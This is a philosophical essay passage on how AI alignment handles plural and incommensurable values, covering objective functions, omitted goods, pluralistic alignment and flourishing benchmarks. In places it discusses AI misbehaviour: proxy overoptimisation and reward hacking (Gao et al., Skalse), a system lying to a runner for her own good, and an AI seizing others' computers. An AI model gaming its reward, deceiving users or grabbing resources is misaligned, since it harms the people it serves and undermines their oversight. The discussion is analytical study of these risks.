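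Developers use objective functions to train chatbots, though chatbots don't usually score outcomes in the world as they write. In a common method, people compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns to predict which answer people will prefer. Developers then adjust the chatbot so that the second model scores its answers highly. The general aim is "alignment", meaning that AI systems should act in line with human intentions and values. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on the subject and found that most don't define values and rely heavily on preferences instead. For a perfectionist, preferences are at best indirect evidence of what is good.

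### Weighted sums and balance

Suppose an AI tutor is choosing among three plans for a student's year. The first would give her 10 units of knowledge and no friendship, written (10,0), the second would give her the reverse, (0,10), and the third would give her 4 units of each, (4,4).

| Weight on knowledge | (10,0) | (0,10) | (4,4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3 | 7 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 0.7 | 7 | 3 | 4 |

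If the two weights add up to 1, the balanced plan always scores 4, and at least one of the others always scores 5 or more. No choice of weights will therefore make the tutor pick the balanced plan, although it is undominated and many people would choose it. The same was true of the balanced career in the choice between law and music. The problem arises because balancing the two goods here means giving up a lot of each. If the balanced plan offered (6,6), the tutor would pick it for any weight on knowledge between 0.4 and 0.6.

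The tutor could also toss a coin between the two extreme plans. On average, the student would get (5,5), which is more of both goods than the balanced plan offers. But in any one year she would either learn nothing or have no friends. Over many years the tosses would roughly even out, so the lottery might suit someone who could recover quickly from a lonely year, but it is a bad way to plan the only year she will spend at a particular school.

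An objective function that multiplies the two goods avoids this. The plans then score 0, 0 and 16, so the tutor chooses the balanced one. But the tutor has to multiply within each possible outcome before it averages. If it averages first, the lottery appears to be worth 5 × 5 = 25, and the tutor will choose it.

Multiplication still ranks every pair of outcomes, as any single objective function must, so it can't treat any of them as incommensurable. Engineers can instead program a system to list all the undominated options. Wang describes researchers who simulated hundreds of policies for distributing donor livers in the United States. They compared the policies by deaths, regional inequality and transport distance, and left the choice among the undominated ones to policymakers. But Wang points out that the options on such a list aren't necessarily incommensurable. Preventing a genocide and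 eating a piece of cake can both be on it, because eating the cake is better in one respect, even though the choice between them is easy. Two options that are exactly equally good can also both be on it.

An AI system with a list of human goods still faces the problem of comparing them when it has to act. Spizzirri (2026) argues in *The Specification Trap* that the system must then apply some implicit weighting, choose arbitrarily or ask a person.

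### Leaving a good off the list

All this assumes that the objective at least mentions every good. In 2020 the computer scientists Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell studied what happens when it doesn't, in a paper called *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, and a system's objective mentions only some of them. The main assumptions are:

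1. More of any attribute makes the person better off, other things being equal.
2. The attributes compete for limited resources, so the system can gain more of one by giving up some of another.
3. Each attribute has a lowest possible level.
4. The system keeps raising its score for as long as it can.

They proved that if this process settles, the attributes missing from the objective end up at their lowest levels. They also worked out when the person's overall situation becomes arbitrarily bad, which depends on how much the missing attributes matter to her as they run out.

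Suppose a council has 12 units of resources, and it takes one unit to produce a point of knowledge, friendship or play. It now uses 3 units on each good, which leaves 3 spare. Its AI system's objective counts knowledge and friendship equally but leaves out play. The system first uses the spare units to raise knowledge and friendship to 4.5 points each. It then moves resources away from play until knowledge and friendship are at 6 points each and play is at 0. If the overall value is the product of the three goods, it rises from 27 to about 61 and then falls to 0. If it is their sum, it rises from 9 to 12 and stays there. Good early results are therefore weak evidence that the objective is complete, and the harm of leaving out a good depends on how far other goods can make up for it.

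The second assumption is the most open to doubt, because goods can also support each other. A system that maximises knowledge may preserve friendship if people need friends to learn. But this kind of support doesn't always protect a good. In the earlier model of the council's budgets, friendship added to knowledge, but spending on classes raised knowledge twice as much as spending on the club. A system with knowledge as its only objective would spend nothing on the club, and friendship would fall.

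Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. The system could leave the attributes its objective omits as they are, which requires some way of detecting changes in them, or people could revise the objective as they see the results. Spizzirri gives a more general argument for revision. As AI systems change the world, they also change what words like "consent" and "transparency" require, so a fixed statement of values will eventually stop fitting the cases it has to cover.

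In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton tested the rise and fall in language models. They used one reward model as a stand-in for true human judgement and trained other models to imitate it. When they optimised a chatbot's answers against an imitation, the scores the answers received from the stand-in rose at first and then fell. In the same year, Joar Skalse and colleagues made the mathematics more general by asking when a system can raise its score on a substitute objective without any risk of lowering its score on the true one. They proved that, if the system can choose any policy, including randomised ones, this is possible only when the two objectives rank all policies identically or one of them scores all policies equally. Harm is therefore possible with almost any substitute, though they didn't show how likely it is.

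In a February 2025 talk at Oxford, reported in Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, Ruth Chang drew the more radical conclusion that engineers should build small, specialised systems that process facts about value directly. She thinks that no measure free of value judgements can stand in for a value across a wide range of circumstances. Her example was a hiring program that looks for applicants whose CVs resemble those of current staff, and so may mark people down just for being demographically different. It isn't clear how a hiring system could process facts about value directly, since somebody still has to tell it which candidates are good, and it will learn from those examples.

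### Returning hard choices to people

A complete list of goods would still leave the problem of incommensurability. In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang proposes that engineers design machines to recognise hard choices, meaning choices between options on a par. As Wang quotes the proposal, the machine should then "halt its processing and await human input".

Her reason is that the chooser's own commitment can settle such a choice. In an example Cheng reports, Tom, Dick and Harry are on a par as partners for a woman until she commits herself to Harry, which makes him the best partner for her. A machine might predict that she will choose Harry, but its prediction doesn't commit her to him. If the machine chose for her, she would have Harry without the commitment that would have given her most reason to be with him.

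Chang also thinks that existing methods for handling uncertainty don't work for options that are on a par, because they address a different problem. If someone is merely uncertain which option is better, or if the options are incomparable, she thinks nothing about how the options relate rules out tossing a coin. If they are on a par, she thinks their relation does rule it out. Her claim about uncertainty seems hasty. A doctor who doesn't know which of two drugs is safer for a patient should order a test if there is time, and a machine in the same position also has a reason to ask for help.

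The most serious practical objection to Chang's design is speed. A self-driving car may face many trade-offs between safety and progress in a single journey, and Wang notes that handing them all to the driver would defeat the purpose of the car and could be dangerous. Wang also notes that people have let ordinary software make decisions for years without requiring it to recognise hard choices. Chang's design is therefore better suited to rare and important decisions, such as choosing a career.

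Even then, the person who answers may not be the one whose life the decision affects. If a hospital's software pauses and prompts a manager to divide a budget between hip operations and mental health care, the manager can commit herself to a policy, but she can't make the patients' commitments for them. Her decision may need the support of a vote or a public hearing, and Chang's account of personal commitment doesn't provide for that.

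Wang suggests that a machine could detect hard choices by using several objective functions with slightly different weights. When the functions rank different options first, the system treats the choice as hard. This would implement the earlier model with many admissible weights in software. Wang has not tested the idea, and someone would still have to decide which weights to admit. The proposal also has the earlier model's problem with balance, because a function that only adds the goods would never rank the tutor's balanced plan first.

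Detecting a hard choice doesn't resolve it. Wang thinks people can resolve one by deliberating until they come to prefer an option, which changes what they care about. An AI system that did the same would have to revise its own objectives. This might be useful when no human can respond in time and tossing a coin seems wrong. But if people can't predict how a system will change its objectives, they have less reason to trust it with important choices. Wang leaves open whether the benefit is worth the risk.

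### Many outlooks, or a fixed floor?

Many researchers think AI systems should represent the variety of people's values rather than average them. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, describe three versions of this "pluralistic alignment", taken from a 2024 paper by Taylor Sorensen and colleagues. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether she should enter a convent. An "Overton" system sets out the range of reasonable answers. A "steerable" system answers from a particular perspective if she asks for it, such as a Catholic adviser's. A "distributional" system gives each answer about as often as people in a given population would.

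This kind of pluralism is about the variety of people's outlooks, so it differs from value pluralism, the view that there are many distinct goods. A system could represent a thousand people who each believe in a different single good, and none of their outlooks would be pluralist. It could also represent the grass-counter's opinion perfectly without giving any reason to think she is right.

Kazeev and Phan object that a system matching local opinion would have to endorse physically punishing children where most people support it. They cite an estimate that about 30% of adults worldwide believe a child can't be brought up properly without physical punishment. Sorensen and colleagues allow developers to exclude unreasonable answers, but Kazeev and Phan think these limits should come first and that developers should state them openly.

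Mushkani (2026), in *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses*, raises a different worry, that a system can represent many opinions while its developers alone decide what those opinions are about. In one project, members of 30 community organisations helped train a model that generates images of public spaces. They proposed 634 concepts, which workshops reduced to six criteria, including safety, comfort and inclusivity. Participants then made 37,710 comparisons between pairs of images, and the training method used majority votes to pick one preferred image from each pair. People favoured the new model's images more often than the old model's, but they also gave many neutral answers. Mushkani suggests that some of these may reflect disagreement or balanced trade-offs that nobody should force into a preference. Developers could keep the neutral answers and let residents challenge the six criteria,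 though they would still need some criteria to train a model.

As an alternative, Kazeev and Phan propose a fixed floor with variation above it. The system's objective is competence, which means solving the user's problem. Factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness are constraints it may not break to be more competent. They explain that honesty can't just be one more item in a weighted sum, because a system that optimised only for results would learn to lie to people for their own good. For example, it might exaggerate a runner's progress to get her through marathon training. Above the floor, the system can adapt its language and customs, and give different advice to people who weigh family duty against independence differently.

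Critics may say that this floor reflects Western culture. Kazeev and Phan reply that each part of it is judged against something other than popular opinion, such as facts or results. That makes the standards easier to check, but it doesn't show that they are the right ones. A chatbot's speed can also be checked against facts, and that doesn't show that speed belongs in the floor.

A bigger problem is that the floor doesn't clearly exclude Kazeev and Phan's own example. Hitting children at home is lawful in more than 130 jurisdictions, and a system could give accurate, honest and lawful advice on how to do it. Kazeev and Phan allow developers to block lawful but harmful requests. They might add that a competent system would mention the evidence that hitting children damages their development. But on their account, the user's goal determines what counts as success. If a father wants only immediate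 obedience, the system can refuse him only by judging that the child's health and security matter more. That is a judgement about human goods, and the floor doesn't contain any. Nussbaum's thresholds would supply one, since bodily integrity is on her list.

### Describing values more fully

Preferences also leave out people's reasons. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) describes how a wish for meaningful connection becomes an engagement figure on a social network, then a count of daily users for the company and finally quarterly revenue for investors. Someone who scrolls all evening because she is lonely looks the same in the data as someone enjoying her friends' news. Written principles keep more of the meaning but can be very vague. If a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, an instruction to "be helpful" could support giving them, refusing or explaining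 the ideas behind them.

Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value", which record what a value is for, how it relates to other values and what would count as an improvement on it. In one existing method, a language model interviews people about a difficult case, such as how a chatbot should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. It asks what they would pay attention to in choosing a reply, rather than whether they are for or against abortion, and looks for criteria they see as more than a means to something else. Two people who disagree about abortion may both mention compassion.

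The proposal is meant to leave people free to hold their own values, much as a grammar leaves them free to say what they like. But it would also count the grass-counter's project as a value, because counting every blade is a criterion she really uses and isn't a means to anything else. Excluding her project as a mere obsession would impose a view of the good life after all. Edelman and colleagues could accept her project and say that they want to represent what people value, not to judge it. A perfectionist would then need something more than the proposal offers. Edelman and colleagues also describe work on these models as "still mostly theoretical".

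Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, make human flourishing itself a goal. They think most alignment research tries to prevent harm, and that a system could avoid every known harm without doing anyone much good. They compare a better system to a doctor or lawyer, who offers knowledge and judgement but leaves the final decision to the patient or client.

One approach draws on hedonism, desire theories, objective lists and perfectionism together, because virtue can lead to achievement, which can bring satisfaction and happiness. This works when the theories support the same action, but it gives no guidance when they conflict. For example, someone who spends her life counting blades of grass may be happy and have what she wants. Her life then goes well according to hedonism and desire theories, but not according to perfectionism or most objective lists.

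Laukkonen and colleagues recognise that a system designed to improve people could become paternalistic, so they propose that flourishing should be "user-authored". A user might ask the system to hold her to her long-term aims, for example by making her attempt a Spanish sentence before it translates for her. It is hard to object to help she has asked for. But if users have the final say about what flourishing is, the system promotes their considered desires rather than a perfectionist target. If they don't, it is again open to the charge of paternalism. As a middle course, the system could tell the grass-counter once what she may be missing and then help her count. A good friend would do something like this, but the system could be giving the same advice to a billion people.

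### Promoting mathematics mathematically

Each proposal so far treats goods as things for a system to represent, protect or produce. The Gradient's *After Orthogonality* argues that this misdescribes how people pursue them. A mathematician ordinarily tries to do good mathematics and hopes that it will lead to more, rather than choosing whichever action would produce the most good mathematics. The essay's slogan is "promote x x-ingly", meaning that one should promote friendship in a friendly way and honesty honestly.

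This is partly a claim about safety. If scientists tried to spread the truth by whatever means worked, some would use bribery and fraud, and others would find it harder to correct them. When scientists have to rely on good research, their mistakes are easier to catch. The essay gives the example of a government that sets up a secret police to protect democracy and pays it more whenever it reports finding an enemy, which soon gives the police an interest in finding enemies.

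For qualities such as honesty and kindness, the essay sketches a rule that an AI system could follow. In the case of honesty, an action's value is its own honesty, up to some limit, plus the honesty of the agent's later actions, up to a lower limit. If the limits are 10 and 3, a lie worth 0 can't beat a fully honest answer, however much honesty it would bring about later. But an answer worth 9 could beat one worth 10 if it added 2 points of future honesty.

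It is hard to say where an activity ends. An AI mathematician would be doing mathematics when it wrote a proof, but it is less clear that it would be doing mathematics when it bought more computers, or when it took everyone else's. The essay raises this problem and admits that the answer isn't simple. It suggests that activities like fundraising and maintenance have their own standards, and that a system should carry out all of them kindly, honestly and peacefully. That seems right, but it means that the system's safety depends mostly on kindness and honesty rather than on the nature of mathematics.

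The essay's other main claim is that when two apparent goods promote each other, this is some evidence that both are worth caring about for their own sake. The claim generalises an observation by the mathematician Terence Tao that mathematics which is good in one way, such as a clear definition, tends to lead to mathematics that is good in others, such as a strong theorem. Tao tentatively took this as a sign that there is a single underlying quality of good mathematics. The essay's claim would explain why people defend quantum physics by mentioning its applications, even when they think the physics is worth having anyway.

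A simpler explanation is that people asking for money know that funders care about applications. Causal links also seem to favour the wrong things. Wealth helps people to get more wealth, and it promotes health and education too, but few philosophers think it is good in itself. Duels also used to lead to more duels. Bertie Wooster's afternoon of throwing cards into a hat led to nothing in particular, but seems no worse for that. The essay claims only that such links are part of what makes an activity excellent, so these cases don't refute it, but they suggest that the links are weak evidence without an independent reason to value the activity.

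### Could a consequentialist agree?

A consequentialist, who judges actions by the value of their outcomes, can easily accept the advice to promote honesty honestly as a rule of thumb. Lies tend to come out, and people who allow themselves to lie for a good cause find many causes that seem to justify lying. The Gradient's essay itself says that a government trying to maximise democracy would probably do best to stick to democratic methods.

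The disagreement appears in unusual cases. Suppose one lie would certainly prevent a thousand others and do no further harm. A consequentialist who cares only about the total amount of honesty should tell it. She could count her own lie as an additional bad outcome, but it would be only one against a thousand. To refuse, she would have to give her present lie more weight than other people's lies or her own later ones, as the essay's rule does. By the essay's own account, she could still write the rule as a function to maximise, but she would have given up the idea that the outcome matters and that it makes little difference who does what to bring it about.

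The essay also replies that a total such as "overall philosophical excellence" means little outside the activity of philosophy. A philosopher trying to write a good book never has to decide whether, if Aristotle's work was the best ever written, we should fill the universe with copies of ancient Greece. But a government deciding how many universities to fund has to compare different amounts of philosophy, and an AI system advising it might have to as well. The reply is a good reason to distrust totals in strange cases, but it doesn't show that they are meaningless in ordinary ones.

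A consequentialist can more readily accept the claim that causal links are a sign of intrinsic worth, since she can consistently think that knowledge is both useful and good in itself. The essay says that consequentialists tend to treat something's usefulness as a reason to doubt that it also has value of its own. They may do so, but the doubt comes from a general question about evidence. If knowledge is useful, people would probably value it whether or not it was good in itself. Street makes a similar argument about evolution. Anyone who takes causal links as a sign of intrinsic worth has to answer that argument, whether or not she is a consequentialist.

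### A benchmark for flourishing

Developers can test some of these ideas on existing models. In *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing*, Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues (2025) put 1,229 questions to 28 language models and scored each model on faith and on the six areas covered by the Global Flourishing Study's index.

The six areas come from the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele, who regarded a religious community as a path to flourishing, not as one of its main components. Gloo, the company that directed the research, added faith as a seventh area after the Barna Group, an organisation that studies faith and culture, reported that people active in a church tend to flourish more. This is a correlation, and even a causal link would show only that faith promotes other goods. Finnis would welcome the addition because he thinks religion is a basic good, while Hurka would leave it out.

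The test combines the scores by geometric mean, which multiplies n scores together and takes the nth root. Two scores of 64 have a geometric mean of 64, but scores of 100 and 28, which have the same ordinary average, have a geometric mean of only about 53. A model therefore can't easily make up for a bad score in one area with a good score in another. Multiplying knowledge and friendship, as the AI tutor did, has the same effect.

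OpenAI's o3 came first with 72 out of 100. It scored 88 for finances and 43 for faith, and would have scored 78 overall without the faith score. It answered 74% of the factual questions on world religions correctly, so its low faith score doesn't mean it was ignorant about religion. Its advice on questions of faith also scored 43, and it scored 25 for how well its answers on other subjects supported faith where the judge thought faith was relevant. Readers who think advice about pensions needn't support anyone's faith won't see the last score as much of a fault.

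Other features of the test depend on contestable judgements. Language models, including one of OpenAI's, judged the written answers while playing experts in each area. Hilliard and colleagues tested each model once, and they call their target of 90 "somewhat arbitrary". They also gave the lowest score to responses that deferred to someone else or didn't answer the question. A system that followed Chang's proposal and handed a hard choice back to the user could therefore score zero for that answer.

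All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about the models people use now. The test also measured answers to single questions, not the effects of following the advice. Laukkonen and colleagues recommend studies that follow users over time, to see whether an AI system helps them build skills and relationships or makes them dependent on it.

### How models handle conflicts of value

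In 2025 Jifan Zhang and colleagues gave twelve leading models scenarios in which two legitimate principles conflict, such as a business's interests and fairness to its customers. They found more than 70,000 cases in which the models' answers diverged significantly. The principles that developers had written for their models often didn't determine which one should give way. Laukkonen and colleagues describe the same gap in training that uses one model to judge another's answers against a list of principles. When two of those principles conflict, nobody can easily inspect how the judging model chooses between them.

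If the values really are incommensurable, two models could reasonably choose differently, as two people could, without either making a mistake. For that reason, some newer tests look at a model's reasoning. MoReBench, from 2025, uses lists of considerations that experts think a good answer should include or avoid, and covers five ethical theories. In its results, a model's ability in mathematics or coding didn't predict its score. Laukkonen and colleagues report a 2026 proposal by Julia Haas and colleagues to accept a range of reasonable answers and to check whether a model gives in when someone pushes back. Both methods allow for more than one good answer, but someone still has to decide which considerations matter and which answers are reasonable.

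None of the studies that Wang reviewed distinguishes incommensurable options from equally good ones. Some assume that a model must either prefer one option or be indifferent, and others count any conflict between principles as a dilemma. Wang doubts that studying a model's choices could settle whether options are incommensurable, because people would also have to reflect on what the options are worth. But researchers could at least repeat the experiment with the lawyer and the artist on a model. If the extra holidays didn't lead it to prefer either career, its answers would be consistent with incommensurability, but also with ignorance, as people's answers are.
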